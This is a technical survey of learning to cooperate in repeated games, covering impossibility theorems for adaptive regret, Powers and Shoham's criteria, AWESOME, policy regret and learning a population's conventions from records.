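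A learner could decide at random, at the start, whether it will ever settle. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when its partner plays at random. The partner that rewards a neglected action then causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the partner that outwaits the learner causes a regret of at least γ · ((N − 1)/N − δ). Raising γ lowers the first bound but raises the second.

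Let x = (N − 2)/N − δ. The outwaiting partner causes regret of at least γx, since (N − 1)/N is larger than (N − 2)/N. The learner does best by choosing γ so that x − γ = γx. This gives γ = x/(1 + x) and regret of at least x²/(1 + x). Since x is less than 1, this is more than x²/2, the bound in the theorem. The table gives the values for very small δ.

| Actions | Best γ | x²/(1 + x) | Bound in the theorem |
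|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.356 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.480 |

For the corridor game the formula gives zero, but only because the proof's approximations favour the learner. With two sides to choose from, a learner that settles picks the unrewarded side with probability at least 1/2 and then averages a payoff of 1/2, so its expected loss is at least 1/4. A learner that never settles loses 1/2. If δ is negligible, the learner's regret is therefore at least (1 − γ)/4 with one partner and γ/2 with the other. The larger of these bounds is smallest when γ is 1/3, where both equal 1/6, so at least one partner always causes a regret of 1/6 or more.

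### How far the result reaches

In the theorem, the partner is designed after the learner, based on how that learner works. No single partner defeats every learner. A learner that explores forever would soon discover that action 7 is rewarded, and a learner that settled on any action would satisfy the partner that outwaits explorers. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of cooperation with every open-ended partner, but it leaves open how well an algorithm does on average over a realistic mixture of partners, V(A, μ).

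Whether anyone would build such a partner depends on what they would gain. Clifton and Riché's exploiter also simulated the algorithm it faced, and earned more as a result. But if both players share the payoffs of the coordination game and have ten actions, a partner that outwaits the learner earns about 0.1 a round when it could earn 1. Loftin and Oliehoek allow the partner any strategy and leave its payoffs out of the proof. Deliberate sabotage seems unlikely in a cooperative task, and it is easier to imagine a partner that happens to adapt too slowly for a particular learner.

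The partner should also be computable. The partner that rewards a neglected action is, since it needs only a fixed action and a fixed number of rounds. The partner that outwaits the learner may not be, because it has to simulate the learner until a change of action is nearly certain, and that simulation might never end if the learner has already settled on an action permanently. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore left open whether some computable algorithm could guarantee no adaptive regret against all computable open-ended partners, and no later paper seems to have settled the question.

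The exact count for the corridor game suggests the answer is no. If a learner has any chance of settling when its partner plays at random, then it loses some payoff against some partner that rewards an action it neglects, and this partner is computable. If the learner has no chance of settling, the simulation of its next change always ends, so the partner that outwaits it is computable too. But this argument doesn't establish a fixed minimum loss, and a computable learner might still bring its regret close to zero.

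Another limitation is that V is an average over infinitely many rounds. A learner could explore for a million rounds without adding to its regret, so the theorem is not about slow learning. Real matches end, which generally makes the learner's task harder. For example, no learner could outlast the 528-round wait in a 500-round match.

The theorem's other conditions favor the learner, which knows the payoff table, sees every move, has unlimited computing power and only has to do as well as the best fixed action. By contrast, *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) develops a measure that compares the learner with strategies that can change over time.

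Nor does it help to forgive the learner's mistakes in the score instead of requiring forgiving partners. Loftin and Oliehoek define open-ended regret by comparing the learner with what e would earn after the worst possible history:

max over e of [min over h of V(e, B | h)] − V(A, B).

(Strictly, the minimum is a greatest lower bound.) With the two unforgiving partners, either action earns 1 per round after the worst history, so the coin-tossing learner, which averages 3/2, has a regret of −1/2. But the partners in the theorem's proof treat every history alike in the long run, so both measures give the same regret for them and the impossibility result still holds.

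### Earlier results on predicting rational players

Economists had met a similar obstacle when they asked whether rational players learn to predict each other. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that no prediction rule works against every partner. Whatever rule is used to forecast the probability that the partner will go left, a partner can go right whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and left otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Loftin and Oliehoek's outwaiting partner likewise exploits the learner's own rule to make it fail.

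Limiting the possible partners to a few simple ones doesn't remove the problem. In one of Nachbar's examples, each player believes that the other always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin every round. A sensible reply is to guess in the first round and then keep copying the partner's first move. Suppose two robots in the corridor reason this way, and one guesses left while the other guesses right. They collide, both change sides, and collide again. Each has now seen the other use both sides, so it concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser both sides are equally good, so neither robot has a reason to change sides again, and they may keep colliding forever. Each acts rationally given its beliefs, but those beliefs don't include the possibility that its partner is learning too.

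Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that this conflict is general. For a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together:

- A player would learn to predict any partner that its beliefs allow for.
- Each player has a best reply among the strategies that its partner thinks possible.
- The beliefs are diverse, which means, roughly, that if they allow for a strategy they also allow for simple variants of it.

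Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs or learning rules. Their main example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Before play starts, small random amounts are added to each player's payoffs, and only that player knows the amounts.

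If one player is sure to choose heads, a partner that predicts this will exploit it. So both players can predict each other well only if both randomise. But a rational player randomises only when its two actions are exactly equally good, and because the random additions to the payoffs come from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. This argument is harder to extend to players who plan ahead, because they might use patterns that involve no randomness. Foster and Young proved that if the additions are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium.

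The prospects for learning are better in games of common interest. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replied to Nachbar that a player needs to predict only partners who are themselves choosing well. In a coordination game, a partner that makes the player's strategy fail also hurts itself, so a rational player need not prepare for it. Norman shows that this weaker requirement makes rational learning possible in many coordination games, though the difficulty remains in games like matching pennies.

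### Requiring the partner to adapt rationally

Loftin and Oliehoek propose a similar solution, but they would require the partner to have a reason for adapting rather than limit how long it may take to respond. They sketch two versions of this idea.

Computational rationality requires that the partner's program be a best reply to its beliefs about the learner and that no simpler program do equally well. The partner described earlier plays left until the learner plays right, and then plays safe for ever. If it is certain that the learner will always play left, its threat to play safe is not rational, because playing left in every round is simpler and earns just as much. If it thinks the learner is equally likely to repeat left or right, an adaptive program is worth the extra complexity, because it earns 2 a round in the long run, while any fixed action would average 1.

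This requirement would also exclude the partner that rewards only action 7 after 1,000 rounds, at least if that partner believes the learner will play at random for the first 1,000 rounds and then either settle on 7 or stay random. The partner could earn the same with a much simpler program that plays 7 in every round.

The other version uses a cognitive hierarchy. Level-0 players follow fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to those strategies, and higher-level players respond to what they believe about players who adapt. A designer could then assume that no partner is above a certain level. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that this might exclude partners whose behaviour wouldn't make sense against any plausible learner, but they give no algorithm with a guarantee under either version.

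One difficulty is deciding how rational a partner has to be. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) measures an algorithm by the most its user could earn by abandoning it, divided by what the user earns by following it. For fictitious play, this ratio can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. A strict limit on the ratio would therefore exclude fictitious play, which the class of open-ended partners was meant to include. The same paper presents two algorithms whose users can never gain by abandoning them if each player sees the other's moves perfectly.

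Nachbar's colliding robots raise a more serious problem, because both respond optimally to their beliefs and still fail. Rational adaptation can't guarantee cooperation unless each partner's beliefs also allow for the other's learning. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) therefore requires "socially intelligent" agents to be individually rational and also able to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes with one another, a requirement the two robots would not meet.

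## Guarantees that hold against a specified class of partners

No algorithm can learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner, so a designer who wants a guarantee must either weaken it or restrict it to fewer partners. In both cases the theorem covers every partner with a specified property, including partners nobody has written yet. A stationary partner, for example, chooses its move with the same probabilities in every round, whatever has happened before. A theorem about stationary partners therefore covers a robot, not yet built, that swerves left 70 per cent of the time in every round. It does not cover tit-for-tat, which is older than most algorithms in the field, because tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move.

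### A floor against every partner

Safety is the weakest guarantee but covers the most partners. Powers and Shoham define it as earning an average payoff of at least the maximin value, minus a small margin, against any partner. The simplest algorithm that provides it plays the maximin strategy in every round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an algorithm can guarantee itself at least 1 point a round against any partner by always defecting, although mutual cooperation would bring 3. No higher guarantee is possible, because one possible partner always defects, and no algorithm can average more than 1 point a round against it in the long run.

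An algorithm can aim for more than its maximin payoff and still guarantee that payoff if it tracks its average and switches to the maximin strategy whenever the average drops too far. A partner can still exploit it, however. Suppose a player cooperates with a partner for 1,000 rounds at 3 points each, and the partner then defects in every later round. The player could cooperate for another 2,000 rounds, earning nothing, before its overall average fell to the maximin payoff of 1.

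Algorithms whose external regret tends to zero are also safe. Some single action would have earned at least the maximin value against whatever mix of actions the partner has played, and these algorithms do about as well as the best single action. But Powers and Shoham point out that such an algorithm has to defect even against tit-for-tat, so it gives up the gains from cooperation.

### Powers and Shoham's three criteria

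In 2004 Powers and Shoham combined safety with two more demanding criteria. For any small margin ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds after which the algorithm meets each criterion with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Targeted optimality: against any partner in a chosen class, the algorithm averages within ε of the best possible reply.
- Compatibility: against its own copy, it averages within ε of the lowest payoff it could get in any stage-game equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
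- Safety: against anyone, it averages within ε of the maximin value.

The required number of rounds may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink, which excludes algorithms that succeed only in the limit. The first criterion leaves the class of partners open, so a designer can choose a class that suits the partners that seem likely.

Compatibility can be a weak requirement. In the corridor game it requires a payoff of 1, which rules out the coin-tossing equilibrium, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma two copies that always defect satisfy it with 1 point each. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, two players who yield get 2 each, two who dare get nothing, and if only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Compatibility there requires only 1 point, which is also the maximin value, although two copies that took turns daring would average 2.5 each. Compatibility also applies only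 to exact copies, so it does not cover a program by another author or even another version of the same algorithm.

### How their algorithm tests its partner

Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm that meets all three criteria when the chosen class is the stationary partners. (It took part in the MALT tournament under the name Meta.) It begins with a strategy called Bully, which commits to whatever would pay most if the partner responded with its own best reply. The algorithm then works as follows:

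1. It plays Bully for a fixed number of rounds.
2. During a second period it keeps playing Bully as long as that pays about as well as expected. If recent payoffs are too low, it switches with a set probability in each round to a best reply to the partner's past moves.
3. It compares the partner's moves in the opening rounds with those in the latest rounds. If the proportions are close, it treats the partner as stationary and plays the best reply to the whole record from then on. If they differ but Bully is paying well, it stays with Bully. Otherwise it plays the best reply to recent moves, and updates this every round.
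4. For the rest of the match it plays the maximin strategy for a while whenever its average falls too far below the maximin value.

The second step is random so that two copies playing Chicken are unlikely to yield at the same moment, which would leave neither with the advantage. Both start by daring and score nothing, until one copy, usually alone, yields. That copy classifies its partner, which has dared in every round, as stationary and keeps yielding for 1 point a round. The other copy detects that its partner has changed and that Bully now earns 4 points, so it keeps daring.

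The test misclassifies tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bully defects because the partner's best reply in the stage game is to defect whatever Bully does. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then copies the defections. Bully earns the expected 1 point a round, so the algorithm never switches to another strategy. The partner's early and late moves look almost the same, so the algorithm classifies it as stationary and keeps defecting. The algorithm averages about 1 point a round when it could have earned 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because tit-for-tat isn't stationary.

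The number of rounds needed under the theorem is proportional to (b/ε)³ · (1/δ), where b is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Halving the margin ε therefore takes eight times as many rounds. Powers and Shoham left out the proof because of its length.

Loftin and Oliehoek note that Powers and Shoham's 2005 paper dealt with a wider class, partners whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last k actions. Tit-for-tat belongs to this class with k equal to 1, so targeted optimality for this class requires about 3 points a round against it. The learner can test such a partner without lasting damage, because a mistake stops affecting the partner's behaviour after k rounds. But with two actions per player, the partner may behave differently after each of 2^k sequences of the learner's actions, and a learner that knew nothing else about the partner would have to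 try them all. There are two such sequences for k = 1 and 1,024 for k = 10.

Powers and Shoham call all formal requirements, including their own, "merely baseline guarantees" and insist on empirical tests as well. They ran a tournament for this purpose, in which their algorithm earned more than its rivals against every partner shown except its own copy. The tit-for-tat example supports their view, since an algorithm can meet all three criteria and still do badly with one of the best-known strategies in the field.

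### How AWESOME differs

AWESOME also tests whether its partners are stationary, but it keeps testing throughout the match. In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm set out to meet two minimal requirements: the algorithm should learn a best reply to stationary partners, and copies of it should converge to an equilibrium of the stage game. An earlier algorithm met both only for two players with two actions each, and only if each player could observe the other's action probabilities. AWESOME works with any finite number of players and actions, and requires observing only the moves played.

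AWESOME stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It first computes an equilibrium and plays its own part in it. It divides the match into periods called epochs, and after each one it compares every player's moves with the equilibrium. If they match closely, it keeps playing the equilibrium. If they don't, it picks an action at random and repeats it, changing only if another action would have done significantly better in the latest epoch. From then on it compares each epoch with the one before, and if any player's behaviour has shifted too much, it discards its history and restarts. It applies the same tests to its own moves, so that copies of AWESOME restart together.

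This would fail if epochs had a fixed length. Suppose the equilibrium requires a fair coin toss, each epoch lasts 100 rounds, and the test allows the share of heads to differ from one half by less than 10 percentage points. A player tossing a fair coin would fail this test about 6 per cent of the time and have a 0.3 per cent chance of passing it 100 times in a row, so AWESOME would keep restarting for ever. It would also never detect a partner whose probabilities differed from the equilibrium by less than the tolerance.

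Conitzer and Sandholm solve this by making the epochs longer and the tests stricter as the match goes on. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a false alarm in an epoch of N rounds with tolerance ε is at most 1/(4Nε²). If each epoch is 100 times as long as the last and the tolerance halves each time, a limit that starts at 25 per cent falls to 1 per cent, then to 0.04 per cent, and so on. The chance that the coin-tosser never causes a false alarm is then at least 74 per cent. If one occurs, AWESOME restarts with the same chance of avoiding another, so it eventually stops restarting.

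AWESOME covers partners that change for a while and eventually become stationary, which Powers and Shoham's algorithm might misjudge in its single test. But AWESOME comes with no limit on how long learning takes, and its fallback isn't safe. If its equilibrium strategy in Chicken is to dare, it gets 0 whenever its partner also dares, although yielding would guarantee it 1.

AWESOME also fails against tit-for-tat. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so AWESOME starts by defecting and tit-for-tat copies it. Once an epoch is long enough that AWESOME does not detect tit-for-tat's single opening cooperation, everyone appears to be playing the equilibrium, so AWESOME keeps defecting.

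Conitzer and Sandholm knew that repeated games have other equilibria, in which players respond to each other's moves. They aimed for a stage-game equilibrium because it always exists, is simple, and remains an equilibrium however the players discount future rewards. Powers and Shoham replied that a criterion should be based on the reward a player receives, and that requiring play to become stationary rules out tit-for-tat, which earns 3 points in self-play. Their objection seems decisive for a cooperative algorithm.

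### Trying strategies for longer and longer

A learner has to judge whole strategies by their results over many rounds to discover that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003) proposes the strategic experts algorithm, which does this. The designer supplies a list of strategies, called experts. The algorithm usually follows the expert with the best record so far but sometimes tries another at random, and it evaluates them over increasingly long periods.

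Short trials are misleading, as a match with tit-for-tat shows. Suppose one expert always cooperates, the other always defects, and trials alternate between them. Tit-for-tat starts each trial by copying the previous expert's last move, so the defecting expert earns 5 points in its first round and the cooperating expert earns 0.

| Rounds in the trial | Average from defecting | Average from cooperating |
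|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 2.97 |

De Farias and Megiddo showed that their algorithm can induce cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while earlier experts algorithms converged to mutual defection. A learner that judged each expert one round at a time would always prefer defection, because cooperation scores higher only in trials of four rounds or more.

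Loftin and Oliehoek explain that the algorithm has no adaptive regret against flexible partners, whose response to any expert becomes apparent within a fixed time. Fictitious play can fall outside this class. The follow or explore method allows the necessary trial period to grow, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds the fourth root is 10, while fictitious play could need another 10,000 rounds to switch.

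*Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) generalised the method and refined the definition of an expert's value when the environment reacts. The guarantee is still that the algorithm does as well as the best expert on its list. If a partner cooperates only with players who alternate between two actions, and no expert alternates, the algorithm can meet this guarantee and still never cooperate with that partner.

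### Policy regret and the partner's memory

Policy regret is the finite-match counterpart of adaptive regret, and it accumulates round by round. Its guarantees depend heavily on what partners remember. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* compares two versions of policy regret by Raman Arora and colleagues. In the 2012 version, the learner's payoff in any round may depend only on its own last m actions. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because it responds only to the previous move, while fictitious play fails it because it counts every move since the match began.

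The 2018 version applies to repeated games and assumes nearly the opposite, that the partner hardly responds to the most recent rounds. A smoothed form of fictitious play could qualify, since one more round barely changes its long-run counts, but tit-for-tat doesn't. The learner also compares itself only with fixed actions. A designer who expects both kinds of partner can't rely on either version alone.

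A partner with a short memory can still be unforgiving. Grim trigger needs to remember only the previous round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and defects otherwise. Its own defection then makes it defect again, so a single mistake has permanent effects. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2013) makes the general point that a partner who remembers the last k rounds, including its own moves, can use those moves to remind itself of anything that happened earlier, and that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against all such partners.

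Blocki and colleagues instead considered partners that forget everything at regular intervals. Their example is a hospital that audits how temporary employees use patient records. Each employee adapts to the audits, then leaves, and a replacement starts with no memory of earlier audits. The hospital can treat each employee's stay as one long move in a larger game and minimise its regret over a series of stays, although the computation can be enormous. The guarantee would not cover a permanent employee who kept reacting to audits from long ago.

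### Repeated policy regret

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* proposes a measure with fewer restrictions. Let U(A, B) be the learner's expected total payoff over T rounds. Its repeated policy regret is

R = max over c in C of U(c, B) − U(A, B).

Here c is a sequence of strategies, one for each round, and C is the set of sequences allowed in the comparison. Each strategy in c may respond to the history. The partner follows the same rules for responding to the history in both terms, but its moves can differ because the histories differ.

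The paper illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, but each has an external regret of 0.4 per round.

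Their regret is almost zero under the new measure. A defection gains 0.4, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and the player then loses 0.6 if it cooperates in that round or 0.8 if it defects again. Only a defection in the last round goes unpunished, so the total regret is 0.4 whatever the match's length.

Low regret under this measure permits cooperation but doesn't ensure it. Two players who always defect also have no repeated policy regret, because no strategy earns more than 0.2 a round against a partner that always defects.

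### The limits that the measure needs

The paper proves that no learner can keep this regret low without three restrictions. The first limits how fast the comparison strategy may change. Suppose a partner hides a coin heads up or tails up, always choosing the side the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time. A comparison strategy that could change freely would guess correctly in every round, so the learner's regret would grow by at least 1/2 per round on average.

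The second restriction is that the comparison strategy must not remember the whole history. Otherwise it could count the rounds and follow a fixed rule such as "heads in round 1, tails in round 2, tails in round 3", which would evade the first restriction.

The third restriction is on the partner's memory. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the partner has two extra moves. It plays one of them in the first round, and which one it plays determines whether it copies or reverses the learner's first action in the second round. From then on it repeats its own previous move. A partner built with knowledge of the learner's design can pick the option that makes it defect forever with probability at least 1/2. Against this partner, the learner averages at most 2.5 points a round, while a better first action would have earned at least 3. After the second round, the partner needs to remember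 only its own last move.

To exclude such partners, the paper limits how much a partner's behavior can depend on past rounds, with a tighter limit for older rounds. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the ratio of the probabilities of any given action after them must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, where γ is a number below 1.

The proofs for two of the paper's three algorithms need a small γ, at most 1/8 for two players. If L = 0, differences in the history can then change the partner's probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, for example from 8/15 to 7/15, so the partner can hardly reward or punish anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defection gains at least 1 point immediately, and the partner's reaction lowers the defector's total payoff over all later rounds by at most about a third of a point. Constant defection is therefore the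 best reply to every partner that these two guarantees cover.

### Three algorithms and a Stag Hunt

The paper's three algorithms make different assumptions. In the table, P is the total amount by which the comparison strategy may change during the match, and D is P plus the partner's own changes. The last column holds P or D constant and omits error terms that a longer memory or a better solver would reduce.

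| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Average regret shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation oracle | Fading memories, and a solver for a problem that may be intractable | (P/T)^0.2 | 32 times as many |
| Local regret | Fading memories; the comparison changes the strategy in only one round at a time | (P/T)^0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Slowly changing partners | Short memories, a minimum probability for every action, and gradual changes in the partner's rule | (D/T)^0.25 | 16 times as many |

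The first algorithm divides the match into blocks and starts afresh in each. Within a block, it repeatedly adds random noise to the problem and uses the solver to find the strategy that would have done best so far. The second avoids the hard optimisation problem by making small adjustments in whichever direction would have reduced its losses, but its guarantee covers only changes to a single round.

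The third is the most relevant to cooperation because it allows partners to respond strongly. It excludes exact tit-for-tat, which never cooperates after a defection, but includes a version that makes the opposite move by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Cooperating is worthwhile against this partner, so a learner with low regret must earn about as much as it would by cooperating. The algorithm works with the long-run frequency of each situation and action, so standard methods can solve the problem.

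However, the proven bound is useless for a match of any realistic length. With this error-prone tit-for-tat and a memory of one round, the theorem's constants are so large that the bound guarantees nothing in a match shorter than about 10^40 rounds. The algorithm may learn far faster in practice.

All three algorithms also use the partner's full strategy, meaning its probability of each action after each relevant history, whereas AWESOME needs only the observed actions. An algorithm paired with a stranger's private program would have to estimate these probabilities from the program's moves, and the bounds don't account for errors in those estimates.

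The paper's experiments use Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both outcomes in which the hunters agree are equilibria, but hunting the stag is better only if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. A player who is uncertain about the partner may therefore prefer to hunt hares.

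Both hunters minimised local regret for 100,000 rounds, starting from random strategies, with memories of one, two or three rounds. The experimenters repeated this 10,000 times, and the paper reports that the method led the hunters to the better equilibrium more often. This is encouraging evidence about self-play, but because both hunters ran the same algorithm, it doesn't show how the method would do with a partner that learned in some other way.

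### Does a future partner have the property?

A guarantee is useful only if the designer can tell which partners it covers. The next table shows whether five strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfy four of the properties. Strategies "with errors" make the opposite of their intended move 5 per cent of the time. The version of grim trigger used here depends only on the previous round.

| Partner | Stationary | Depends only on the learner's last k actions | Flexible | Short memory, every action possible |
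|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grim trigger | No | No | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat with errors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger with errors | No | No | Yes | Yes |

After a defection, this version of grim trigger cooperates by mistake about once every 20 rounds, and if the learner also cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation can resume. A version that kept a permanent record of the learner's defections would not recover this way. The two versions behave identically when there are no errors, so error-free matches cannot distinguish them.

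Someone who can read a partner's code may be able to prove that the partner has one of these properties, but observing its behavior can only rule a property out. For example, a partner that has played tit-for-tat for 10,000 rounds may contain an instruction to behave differently in round 10,001. The designer can't use either method on partners that don't exist yet, and has to rely on limits that future programs are likely to share, such as a rule that every participant in a market must follow.

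Language-model agents are easier to examine than most partners in one respect, because a tester with access to the model can present any history and sample the next move many times. To check whether old events matter, the tester could write two histories with the same last ten rounds but different beginnings. With 2,000 samples from each, the difference in cooperation rates would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The result would apply only to those histories and that description of the game. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually cooperated in longer matches but almost never in very short ones.

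None of the theorems above comes with evidence that language models satisfy its conditions, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but that text usually includes its own earlier moves and comments, so it can keep retaliating for an old move indefinitely, as Blocki and colleagues' argument about reminders implies. Random sampling may give every action some chance, but that chance can be far too small for the theorem about slowly changing partners to be useful. The agent's rule may also change abruptly when a company replaces the model. That theorem could allow for a few such changes in a very long match, but not frequent ones.

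The company that deploys an agent could ensure that the agent's behaviour in a match depends only on the other player's last k actions, by showing the model only those actions and keeping no notes between rounds. The agent would then belong to the class in Powers and Shoham's 2005 paper for as long as the company kept the same model and instructions. But it could not remember that a partner had cooperated for a thousand rounds before making one mistake.

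## Learning a population's conventions by watching it

Guarantees for a class of partners usually depend on how each partner works, such as how far back its memory goes, and an outsider can rarely check this. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*) instead describe partners by how well they perform. Their algorithm learns whatever else it needs from records of the partners playing one another. The paper revises their 2024 preprint, which also measured success by the partner's payoff.

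### Socially intelligent populations

The paper's example is an AI assistant that joins a hospital as a second surgeon. Each operation is one round, and each surgeon has a private type, such as experienced or inexperienced, that determines their payoffs. The table gives the payoffs when an experienced surgeon works with an inexperienced one. If they work at different paces, the payoffs don't depend on who is faster.

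| Paces of the two surgeons | Experienced surgeon gets | Inexperienced surgeon gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 7 | 7 |
| Both balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Both fast | 4 | 2 |
| One balanced, one cautious | 4 | 5 |
| One fast, one balanced | 5 | 4 |
| One fast, one cautious | 3 | 3 |

Both surgeons working at a balanced pace is an equilibrium, and so is both being cautious, which pays each of them 1 point more.

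Bandyopadhyay and colleagues rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and call a population socially intelligent if it has two properties. Both allow a small margin ε and a small failure probability δ over a match of T rounds:

- Consistency: whatever its type and whoever its partner, each member's external regret averages at most ε per round, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Compatibility: when two members meet, then with probability at least 1 − δ both average no more than ε below their payoffs in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. This is an equilibrium of the stage game that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

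Two surgeons who always work at a balanced pace have no regret, but they aren't compatible, because they get 6 each instead of 7.

Requiring consistency excludes some good partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with low external regret end up defecting, so tit-for-tat can't belong to such a population. The approach therefore suits tasks in which partners must settle on one of several equilibria, but not those in which the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation.

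A handshake protocol is one way to build a socially intelligent population. The members agree in advance on a code for each type and on one Pareto-optimal equilibrium for each pair of types. In the first k rounds, each member plays the code for its own type, and the two then play the equilibrium for their pair of types. If the partner's opening isn't a valid code, or if the member's regret later grows too large, the member switches to multiplicative weights, an algorithm that favours actions that would have paid well so far and keeps regret low against any partner. Two surgeons might do this without a formal code. Both start cautiously, and one then speeds up over several operations, from which the other learns that their partner is experienced.

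### Measuring the partner's shortfall

The algorithm's aim is low altruistic regret, which adds up over the match

(partner's payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium) − (partner's actual payoff).

If the assistant always works at a balanced pace and the inexperienced surgeon adapts to it, the surgeon gets 6 against a benchmark of 7, so the assistant's altruistic regret is 1 per operation on the table's scale.

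This aim suits an assistant meant to serve its partner, but is less suitable for a program that trades on its owner's behalf, because it doesn't guarantee the program a minimum payoff. It also requires less generosity than its name suggests. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, an algorithm that always dares gets 4 when its partner yields, and the partner gets 1. The algorithm's altruistic regret is zero, because 1 is what the partner gets in the partner's worst equilibrium. A designer who wants a more equal division has to add that requirement separately, and the two sides may not agree on what is fair.

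### Why the algorithm needs records

If the algorithm knew both players' payoffs, consistency alone could be enough. Suppose a robot in the corridor game always swerves left. A partner that also swerved left throughout would earn 1 a round, so a consistent partner must average at least 1 − ε. This doesn't contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem, because their proof uses an inconsistent partner, which rewards only a neglected action. Against a player who repeats any other action, that partner keeps playing at random, although it would earn more by matching the action.

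Private payoffs make the problem harder. In one of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' examples, each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. The partner gets 4 if the algorithm chooses the action that suits the partner's type and 2 if it chooses the other. Since the partner's action never affects its own payoff, it has no regret whatever it does. A population could therefore satisfy consistency without its members revealing their types, and the algorithm would then have to guess a partner's type even with unlimited records. It would guess wrong half the time, so the partner would average 3 points a round instead of 4.

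Compatibility alone allows members to punish any mistake for the rest of the match. The paper constructs a population that uses passwords. For k − 1 rounds each member plays a nearly random sequence, and in round k its partner must give the one correct response to that sequence. After a wrong response, the member plays a worthless action until the end, although this costs it as much as anyone. An algorithm with K recorded matches then has an expected altruistic regret over the whole match of at least

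((T − k)/e) · ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · min{1/2, ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(2K + 1)},

where N is the number of actions and e is about 2.718. With three actions, 1,000 rounds and a 21-round password, there are about a million possible sequences. An algorithm with a million records would still cost its partner at least 90 of the 1,000 points available, and each further round of password doubles the number of records needed.

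A population with both properties can still have a convention that no outsider could guess. In the game where each player's payoff depends on the other's action, suppose the members of one population announce their types in the first round by playing left for the first type and right for the second, and the members of another population use the opposite code. Both populations are socially intelligent, but an outsider who sees left doesn't know which type it means.

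Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case too. A consistent member may lose up to εT points over a match, so it can afford to spend about εT rounds on a password. If the outsider fails, the member switches to another consistent strategy, which need not reveal its type. The expected loss is at least a constant times

(T − k) · min{1/2, (N^(k−2) − 1)/(2K + 1)}, with k about εT.

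With 1,000 rounds, two actions and ε = 0.02, the password can last about 20 rounds. The bound doesn't begin to fall until the algorithm has about 260,000 records.

### Imitate, then commit

With enough records, an algorithm can copy a member at the start of the match and then use the partner's consistency for the rest. The paper's algorithm has four steps:

1. For every history in the records, it calculates how often members chose each action next.
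2. For the first m rounds it chooses actions with those frequencies, or at random if the history isn't in the records.
3. It counts how often each pair of actions occurred in those m rounds. It picks one of the partner's actions with probability equal to that action's share, and looks up how often it played each of its own actions in the same rounds.
4. It plays its own actions with those frequencies in every remaining round.

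Suppose the assistant and the inexperienced surgeon were both cautious in 15 of the 20 copied operations and both balanced in the other five. The surgeon averaged 6.75. The assistant now commits to caution with probability 3/4 and to a balanced pace with probability 1/4. The surgeon's best reply earns 7 if the assistant is cautious and 6 if it is balanced, so the surgeon again averages 6.75. If the assistant instead chose its pace afresh before each operation, with the same probabilities, the surgeon could average only 6.5.

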